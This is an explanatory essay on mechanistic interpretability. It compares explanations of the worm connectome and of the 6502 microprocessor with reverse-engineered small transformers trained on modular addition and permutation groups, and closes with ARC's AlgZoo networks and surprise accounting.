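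Researchers can predict more by using measurements of neurons than by trying to derive everything from the wiring. In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the best of them predicted neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, without any model of what the worm was sensing or doing. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) describes a narrower simulation, of the neurons just upstream of the motor neurons. Its layout comes from the connectome, and its other settings come from brain imaging and electrical measurements. The simulated neurons switched between forward and reverse in the same seemingly random way as real ones.

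Some worm behaviours now have quite detailed explanations. In 2026 Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues at MIT studied how worms turn towards pleasant smells and away from unpleasant ones. SoylentNews reported that they found ten neurons that become active in sequence to detect the smell, plan the turn, and make the worm reverse, turn and move forward again. The activity of the neuron SAA predicted the direction of the coming turn. Removing the chemical tyramine from the neuron RIM largely disrupted both the sequence and the steering.

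Simulations that reproduce behaviour can still be worthless as explanations. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a simulated fruit fly body. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its wiring did not evolve to control any. The trained network had evidently supplied the control that the worm's connectome lacked. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps had similarly supplied the missing computation when they matched an algorithm to networks with random weights.

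### The Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether complete data would solve the problem. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a close variant used in the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the packaging of some of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) connect. They used this wiring to build a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

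Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder activates a chain of one-bit adders. Each adder takes one binary digit from each number and a carry from the adder before it. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and it passes on a carry if at least two are. To add 6 and 3, which are 0110 and 0011 in binary, the adders output 1, 0, 0 and 1 from right to left, and 1001 is 9. Each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. This account connects every level from the transistors to the program, and it is the same whichever game is running.

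Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They damaged the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

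The designers finished the chip in 1975, before any of the three games existed, so they did not design any transistors for Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist with results like these might announce the discovery of Donkey Kong transistors. The games run different programs, which use the chip's instructions in different ways. If only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first frame, any transistor needed only for that instruction will look like a Donkey Kong transistor until someone tests another game that uses the instruction. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs are no easier to interpret, because a broken clock and a broken adder can both leave the screen blank.

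The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as some neurons do with light. Jonas and Kording examined five of these transistors and knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also used a statistical method that infers which regions of the chip influence which others. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which stores results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of these closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but finding them doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

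Jonas and Kording are cautious about applying their results to brains, which differ from chips in many ways. They also concede that they used these methods naively. Damaging the chip would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions it was running, for example by making it repeat one operation. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could also have searched for one. The study leaves open whether better experiments could explain the chip, but it shows that complete data and standard methods don't by themselves reveal the parts that matter. That is a serious warning for anyone who explains a network by ablating pieces of it.

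### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers have a fairly precise idea of what was missing. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting to final conditions. On their account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that such explanations help people intervene, because they show which parts to change to get a different result.

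The worm's connectome lists the entities and much of their organisation but few of their activities, which Randi and colleagues have begun to measure. The chip is a harder case for this account. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor does and how it connects to the others, so their description was complete at the level of transistors, but it didn't identify the adders and registers. Craver's answer is that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A transistor is part of a gate, a gate is part of an adder, and an explanation of how the chip runs a game needs the higher levels as well as the lowest.

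Researchers can also know the higher level first. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities, without saying what in the brain carries them out. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that such an analysis is a mechanism sketch, an explanation with gaps that researchers fill by finding the parts responsible. "The worm plans its turn and then reverses" was a sketch until Kramer and colleagues found neurons for each step. "Fetch, decode, carry out" is a sketch of the processor. On this view a sketch is worth less than a full explanation, but the analysis of 3,510 transistors lacked this one, and anyone who had it would have known what to look for.

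Craver also used mechanisms to explain how different fields come together. He argued that each field of neuroscience adds constraints on the same mechanism, meaning findings that rule out some of the ways it might work. He rejected Nagel's proposal that unification comes from reducing one theory to another. In the study of RID, for example, no field had to derive its claims from another's. The wiring made a route through synapses unlikely, the mutants showed that the signal depends on the release of neuropeptides, and gene expression showed which receptors could detect them.

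Constraints can also accumulate while barely narrowing the possible explanations, as happened with the chip. The findings about the damaged transistors, the brightness and the six signals were all true constraints on how the processor works, but a great many imaginary processors would satisfy all of them.

Craver and David Kaplan argued in 2020 that only relevant details improve an explanation, replying to critics who had accused Craver and his allies of believing that more detail always does. They said that relevance depends on the exact contrast someone wants to explain. To explain why the chip added 6 and 3 to get 9 rather than 5, the carries between the adders are relevant, because without them the output would be 5 (0101 in binary). The circuits that draw the screen are not relevant. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply, because one has to know which details are relevant, and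 the chip's simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second without marking the relevant part.

### Simplifications that stay

Craver and Kaplan treat a missing relevant detail as a defect. Other philosophers think that good explanations leave things out, or even misdescribe them, for good reason. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposed starting with a detailed description of an event's causes and removing or blurring every detail that the event doesn't depend on. Whatever remains explains the event. On this view, an idealisation is a vivid way of marking something as irrelevant. Textbooks often derive the gas law as if molecules never hit one another, which is harmless because the collisions make no difference to the law.

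Angela Potochnik went further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She thinks the world is too complicated, and human minds too limited, for scientists ever to do without idealisations. Scientists look for causal patterns that matter to them, and a false assumption often makes a pattern easier to see. Since different people care about different patterns, they need different idealisations of the same thing.

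Treating the transistors of the 6502 as perfect switches fits Strevens's account very well. Real voltages vary continuously, but the designers made sure that small variations wouldn't change the result. In the worm, the corresponding idealisation is that neurons communicate only through their wiring. It was good enough for tracing the touch reflexes and badly wrong for RID. Potochnik can accept both results, since they concern different patterns. But someone with only the wiring diagram couldn't have known in advance which questions it could be used to answer, and an idealisation is risky when nobody has measured what it leaves out.

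Mazviita Chirimuuta draws a more radical conclusion in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). According to Burnston's (2024) review of the book, she believes the brain is too complicated for any literal description of how it works. Neuroscientists study simplified versions of it that they partly create themselves, by removing tissue from its surroundings or restricting what an animal can do. Each approach simplifies the brain differently, so the resulting descriptions can be unrecognisably different. She expects these descriptions to stay separate or replace one another, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which one describes the brain's true nature.

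Burnston admires the book but objects that ideas in neuroscience change and combine more than she allows. For example, the idea of the reflex passed from older theories of conditioning into modern reinforcement learning. He also complains that she assumes artificial neural networks are unintelligible without considering attempts to break them down into simpler descriptions.

The evidence from the worm gives some support to both of them. Simeon and colleagues trained networks that model a worm's brain as a set of time series to continue, and it's hard to see how anyone would merge these with a map of peptides and receptors. But researchers did merge the wiring, recordings and genetics for the neuron RID. Engineers' descriptions of the chip also merge at every level, but this isn't a fair test of Chirimuuta's claim, because people designed the chip to be describable in that way. A trained network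 is more like a brain in this respect, because nobody designed its insides.

Sandra Mitchell's integrative pluralism lies between these views. In a 2002 article she accepted that scientists need many models, each of which idealises by isolating one cause. The models can remain separate as long as they are only models. But in any actual case the causes act together, so an explanation of that case has to combine them. When RID is active, other neurons receive signals through the wires and peptides that drift to them, so a researcher has to consider both to explain their response. Mitchell's view seems to me to best describe how research on the worm has progressed. It helps less with the chip, because a researcher who combined the findings about damage and brightness would still not have identified an adder.

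### Philosophers on trained networks

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms. They argue that the usual methods in explainable AI each answer one narrow question for one user, and that even many such answers don't add up to knowledge of how a system works as a whole. They recommend a coordinated strategy in which researchers divide a behaviour into simpler functions, find the parts responsible for each, and rebuild the behaviour from those parts.

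Their main example is the work of Olah and colleagues on curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect. They then traced the weights back through five layers and found that simple edge detectors combine into line detectors, and line detectors into curve detectors. To check whether the neurons might be recognising particular curved objects instead, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original neurons did.

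The rebuilding makes this more convincing than the study of the chip, because nobody could build a processor from the knowledge that certain transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong. Still, the curve circuit contains only about 50,000 weights, roughly one per cent of the network, and Kästner and Crook want to explain the whole system. They reply to worries about size by saying that patterns recur within a network and that abstract descriptions are often enough. That may be true for many practical purposes, but such descriptions don't cover every weight.

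Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. If researchers ask for more features, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and nothing in the method determines where to stop. This looks like a failure if the network has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists divide an organism into organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

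Their argument about levels is persuasive, since a gate and an adder are both real parts of the chip. But a narrow test of usefulness is easy to pass. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" supports a correct prediction and a successful intervention, because damaging that transistor stops Donkey Kong and none of the other games tested. The label fails only when someone tries other programs. Williams and colleagues do ask for divisions that work across different research contexts, and their pluralism depends heavily on that condition.

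In 2022, Will Fleisher used theories of idealisation to answer the complaint that many AI explanation methods merely rationalise. These methods explain a network with a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network but works quite differently inside. One such method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the network near that input. Fleisher argues that scientific models also misrepresent their targets and still give people genuine understanding. The comparison is fair only when the surrogate preserves the factors that made a difference to the network's output. Physicists have good reasons to think that collisions between molecules don't matter to the gas law, but a user of LIME rarely has a comparable reason to trust the weighted sum.

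Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in a companion to the paper discussed earlier, propose judging explanations of networks by virtues such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different observations, which they draw from several philosophical traditions. They also borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details spoils it. The two accounts of the chip differ in this last virtue. If a transistor had stopped Pitfall instead, a researcher could have called it a Pitfall transistor by the same reasoning, whereas changing the rule for carrying in the account of the adder makes the sums come out wrong.

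Kästner and Crook expect more success with networks than with brains, partly because researchers can read and change every part of a network exactly. Randi and colleagues had to infer the worms' neural activity from calcium signals and combine results from 113 animals, and the same stimulus often produced different responses. A researcher who runs a network twice on the same input gets the same activations, apart from rounding, and signals travel only along the connections that the architecture specifies.

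So networks avoid the worm's most basic problem, a diagram that omits some of the signals, but they still share the chip's problem, because Jonas and Kording also had exact access to every part. Engineers had already named the chip's real components and could check any answer, an advantage that people who study networks lack. But a researcher can train a small network to perform only one operation, which is close to the experiment Jonas and Kording wished they could have done.

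## A transformer trained on modular addition

The best-known of these single-purpose networks performs modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock it is three, because the count starts again at twelve. If the count starts again at 113 instead, 100 + 30 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and reported fully reverse engineering the algorithm it learned. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still calls that algorithm "fully reverse-engineered". But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that all earlier studies had treated one layer of the network as a black box, and that layer contains more than half of the weights.

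The network receives three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights. There are 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113). Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. The delay, which researchers call grokking, suggests that the network first memorised answers and later learned a rule.

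### Adding angles

The rule places the numbers around a circle. For a frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of the way around the circle, so the number n sits at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. The network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Take a = 100, b = 30 and k = 14, which makes each step 44.6 degrees. After we remove the full turns, 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 30 at 258.1 degrees. The embedding stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.21 and −0.98 for 30. The next stages combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

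cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The results are 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. The network has now added the two angles.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The angle for c = 17 is 38.2 degrees, the same as for a+b, so its score is 0.79² + 0.62² ≈ 1, the highest possible.

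One frequency isn't enough, though. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn, so 25 sits very close to 17 on this circle and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same eight steps end nearly opposite 17, so 25 scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies. If we give them equal weight, 17 gets 5, and the next-highest answers, 1 and 33, get 2.6 each.

### The evidence for the algorithm

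Nanda and colleagues first noticed waves in the weights. They used a Fourier transform to rewrite the embedding as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

They then worked backwards from the output. The table that converts the neurons' activations into scores has 113 rows and 512 columns, but ten directions reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. These correspond to the cosine and sine of each of the five frequencies. According to the algorithm, the activations along each direction should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). For each direction, a single term of that form explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance from one question to another. The sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the final scores.

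Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

The improvement after ablation is good evidence that the discarded part wasn't helping. But an approximation that performs better than the network isn't an exact description of it, and 5 per cent of the variance in the scores remains unexplained. The fit is also looser for individual neurons. A simple formula in the waves of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, but fitted the other 79 less well. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

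The explanation also helped explain why the network suddenly began to answer new questions correctly during training. Nanda and colleagues tested how well earlier versions of the network performed using only the five frequencies. This performance began to improve long before the network's full answers to new questions did. The rule had formed gradually, roughly between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the memorised answers were still interfering with it. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. I find this more persuasive than another good fit to the finished network, because the algorithm wasn't proposed to explain the sudden improvement.

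Four more training runs with the same settings produced the same algorithm but with different sets of three or four frequencies, which makes this a mild case of multiple realisation.

### Clock and Pizza

The identities require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). A single neuron can't multiply its inputs, because it only sums them and cuts off negative results. An attention head can, because it multiplies the information it moves by a share that also depends on the inputs. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, two heads make products in this way, for frequencies 35 and 52, and the other two mainly enlarge the waves from the embedding. The neurons apparently have to produce the remaining products, but the 2023 account doesn't explain how.

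*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when attention can't multiply. Using a modulus of 59, the researchers trained an ordinary transformer and one whose attention never varies, so that it can only add its two inputs together. Both learned the task, but the ordinary one used the method described above, which the paper calls the Clock, while the other used a different method, called the Pizza.

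The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 100 and 30 at frequency 14, the midpoint is (−0.49, −0.17). Its angle is 199.1 degrees, half of 398.2, which is the sum of the two numbers' angles before we subtract a full turn. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

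This method does badly when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza score is therefore the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. This factor is zero for opposite numbers and 0.52 in our example.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to distinguish the methods. They reduced the embedding of the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. With one circle, this network failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network did not. The full network compensates by using several circles,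 since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them, though some networks may combine the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had embeddings that formed clean circles, by a strict measure. In the rest, which were left for later study, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. Nanda and colleagues, however, had found some version of their algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The two studies varied different settings, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the single well-explained network is less typical than it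 first appeared.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues tried every input and found that the neurons in a Pizza network double the midpoint's angle. Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons do this.

Each neuron has a preferred angle. When the midpoint lies roughly in that direction, the neuron is active and raises the scores of answers near twice that angle. In our example, the most active neurons would be those with preferred angles near 199 degrees, and together they would raise the scores of answers near 398 degrees, which is the same as 38. Doubling the angle gives the same result whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on, so a midpoint at 19 degrees would also have led to 38.

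With infinitely many neurons, one for every angle φ, the sum of their effects on answer c would be an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and ReLU means replacing negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. A real network has perhaps a hundred neurons for each frequency, and Yip and colleagues showed that each acts like one rectangle in the approximation of an area under a curve. The neuron's preferred angle fixes where the rectangle stands, and the size of its weights fixes the width.

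In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They also calculated an upper limit on this error from the weights alone, without trying every input. That limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, which they say is because they don't completely understand how the rectangles' errors cancel.

The Pizza formula was also incomplete. It explained 86 per cent of the variance in this network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 98 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that the network uses the Clock algorithm, which requires multiplication that its attention can't do. Yip and colleagues traced the difference between the two formulas to weaker waves at twice each neuron's main frequency, which help most where the Pizza method is weakest, for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

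In 100 of the 151 trained networks, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. In those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies. So the account holds for most networks of this type. But all 151 networks had constant attention, and nobody in this line of work has shown that the account also holds for the neurons of the original network, which has ordinary attention.

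### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. If an explanation of how a network does modular addition captures something general, it should extend to networks trained on other groups.

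Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed such an extension. Matrices can represent the elements of any group, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, these are rotation matrices. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that a network turns its inputs x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer z a score that is largest when z is correct. For rotations, that score is twice the cosine in the Clock.

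Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular set, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3. These sets are cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups of researchers had described the neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. In one common type of circuit, the network assigns a number to each of the five places. Suppose we do y first and then x. One neuron takes the number of the place whose object x moves to place 3 and subtracts the number of the place where y puts object 1. If the two places are the same, the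 combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3, and the neuron stays at zero. If the difference is positive, the neuron activates and lowers the score of every candidate that moves object 1 to place 3.

There is such a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of object and place. The correct answer gets no penalty. As long as the five numbers are all different, every wrong answer gets at least one penalty, because the differences for any candidate add up to zero and so can't all be negative. This explains why the circuit works, which neither earlier account did. The same idea explains why networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size, since the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

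Wu and colleagues then turned the coset account and their own into programs that use a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran both on 100 networks. The coset program never gave a minimum above zero. The program based on their own account gave a minimum of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. But it gave zero for roughly half of the networks, and in many of these they found that some neurons were missing or didn't fit the pattern. They admit that a zero is weak evidence against an account, since a better program based on the same account might guarantee a higher accuracy.

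The dispute is settled for about half of the 100 networks, and only for this one group of rearrangements. The rest still lack an explanation, even though all 100 had the properties that Chughtai and Stander had described. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' ablation experiments on a network for which the coset account can't be right. The results were in the same direction as before, so those experiments could not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

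### Is there one algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) claims that the Clock, the Pizza and the other known solutions are all versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

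Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate sets instead. At frequency 14, the numbers closest to 17 on the circle are 9 and 25, then 1 and 33, because eight steps make almost a full turn. A neuron with this frequency is active when the answer belongs to one such cluster. Other frequencies form other clusters, and the correct answer is the number that the active neurons' clusters have in common.

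They tested far more networks than any earlier study, training transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers on many moduli. Neurons in the first layer almost always followed simple waves, and replacing them with exact waves usually did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact sets.

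The claim is substantive because networks could have solved the task in other ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the Clock with adding lengths along a straight line, as a slide rule does. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of the task. A possible exception is the set of networks that Zhong and colleagues couldn't classify. Some of these may be more ordinary than they look, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other gives the sort of looping curve that Zhong and colleagues saw, but this would need to be checked.

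The unity exists only at an abstract level, however. McCracken and colleagues define the algorithm as choosing some frequencies at random and building neurons that pick out clusters containing the answer. Almost any solution made of waves would fit this description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarises the differences it omits. After the attention layer, a Clock network has added the two angles, which requires multiplication, while a Pizza network has only added the two points. McCracken and colleagues accept such differences and compare the networks to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but predicting what happens after removing all circles but one still requires knowing which version the network uses.

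Their extension to other groups is much weaker. For permutations, they relied on Stander and colleagues' coset account instead of training their own networks, and they don't discuss Wu and colleagues' finding that this account is incomplete. Even for modular addition itself, they say they can't explain how many neurons each frequency needs. They also can't explain why networks use only a handful of frequencies when they learn their own embedding or have more than one hidden layer, but otherwise use about half as many frequencies as the modulus.

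### How complete the explanation is

The original network's algorithm applies to all 12,769 possible questions, and researchers have checked every one.

The explanation covers the weights well but unevenly. The embedding, the attention heads and the output table have known roles. The neurons' incoming and outgoing weights make up 58 per cent of the total. Nanda and colleagues could say what most neurons compute, but not how the pieces produce the required products. Yip and colleagues explained this step in a different kind of network.

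The residual error is about 5 per cent of the variance in the scores, and there is almost no error in the answers. For the neurons of Yip and colleagues' main network, the error is 3 to 5 per cent when measured directly, but they could prove only that it is at most 70 per cent.

The explanation compresses the network very well. A formula with five frequencies describes the answers that the network computes with 227,000 weights. A description of the mechanism has to be longer, but in a network with constant attention, a frequency, an angle and a size describe most of what a neuron does with its 256 weights.

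The levels of explanation also fit together well, from the weights through the waves to the arithmetic. The network has only one behaviour, so integrating explanations across behaviours is trivial.

Much of this success depended on the task. It has so few inputs that researchers could test every claim on all of them, and they knew the correct answer for each. Training with weight decay also helped, because it removed the memorised answers and left a few clean frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues instead used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the weights were much less tidy. At the lowest dropout rate, the networks used eight or nine frequencies, and the cosine formula explained only 71 to 74 per cent of the variance in their scores.

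Most importantly, mathematicians already had the right tool for describing the solution. Multiplication modulo 113 shows why this matters. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that had learned to multiply. They found every frequency in use and didn't attempt a full explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* repeated the analysis with a transform suited to multiplication, and only a few frequencies remained. The network had turned multiplication into addition, much as a table of logarithms does. Modulo 113, for example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. Researchers who knew only the first transform would have concluded that the network had no simple explanation.

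## Networks of 10 to 432 parameters that find the second-largest number

Researchers could explain most of the modular addition network, despite its roughly 227,000 weights, because the weights followed a pattern mathematicians had already named. A far smaller network could be harder to explain if it had no such pattern. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. In the post announcing them, *AlgZoo*, ARC reported that the largest one it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but had not succeeded.

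Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC thinks that fully understanding a language model practically requires understanding these networks. It thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It believes this is probably due in part to confusion about what "full understanding" means, and it offers a definition.

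### Explanations as estimates

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is deduced from the network's structure instead of by running it on examples and counting the mistakes. For a network that chooses among ten positions, a guess of 10 per cent accuracy is already a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. Because such a crude estimate qualifies, ARC uses two tests to judge an estimate's quality.

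One test of a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy compares its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so a method has to do well on average over many versions of a network. If the true accuracy is p, the mean squared error after N random samples is p(1−p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3 per cent, 1,000 samples typically give an error of about 0.7 percentage points, and reducing that error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice, such as a record of how training selected the weights. ARC made outperforming sampling the centre of its research in 2025, according to its *Competing with sampling*.

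The other test, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the network's performance remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The total is the surprise of everything in the explanation that happened to work out, plus the surprise that remains.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through a logical circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This adds 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, but it reduces the surprise of each TRUE to 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107. A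 better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 23 bits, one for the last gate and 22 for the matching pairs of gates and connections. The outputs then add no further surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true.

ARC says we fully understand a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. This number measures how far training narrowed down the possible weights. Nobody knows how to count it exactly, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

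### Ten weights, worked in full

ARC's smallest worked example reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to pick the position of the second-largest, which here is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads its input one item at a time and updates a short list of numbers, the hidden state h, after each item. The hidden state starts at zero, and the update is

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x),

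where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last input, W_oh h gives one score for each position, and the higher score wins. With two neurons, W_hi has two weights and the other two tables have four each.

If we multiply all the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide those out of it by the same number, the network's outputs stay the same. ARC uses this freedom to make the two input weights exactly +1 and −1. The recurrent weights then take the form

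W_hh = (−a, b; c, −d),

where the semicolon separates the rows, a and d lie between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1.

The method is easiest to see when all four are exactly 1. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the hidden state after the 3 is (3, 0). After the 5, the first neuron holds −3 + 5 = 2, and the second holds 0 because 3 − 5 is negative. In general, the first neuron is active at the end when x₁ is larger, and the second when x₀ is larger. Through the output weights, an active first neuron makes the network choose position 0 and an active second neuron makes it choose position 1, so the network always picks the smaller number. ARC built this version by hand, and its accuracy is exactly 100 per cent.

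The trained network is a slightly uneven version of this. When x₀ is positive, the first neuron ends at x₁ − ax₀ and the second at cx₀ − x₁, with negative values again replaced by zero. When x₁ is above cx₀, only the first neuron is active, and the network correctly picks position 0. When x₁ is below ax₀, only the second is active, and the network correctly picks position 1. In between, where the two inputs are close, both neurons are active and the output depends on their relative activations. Negative values of x₀ give three similar cases, so the input plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin.

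In each wedge, the difference between the two scores is ux₀ − vx₁ for some positive u and v. The network can make mistakes only in the two wedges where both neurons are active. There it changes its answer at the line ux₀ = vx₁ instead of at x₀ = x₁. ARC found that u and v agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

We can calculate the error rate from this. A slope that is wrong by 1 part in 2,048 turns a 45-degree line by half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The two wedges together span 1/2,048 of a radian, out of the 2π in a full turn. The inputs come from a bell curve that is equally dense in every direction around the origin, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured, and finding it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

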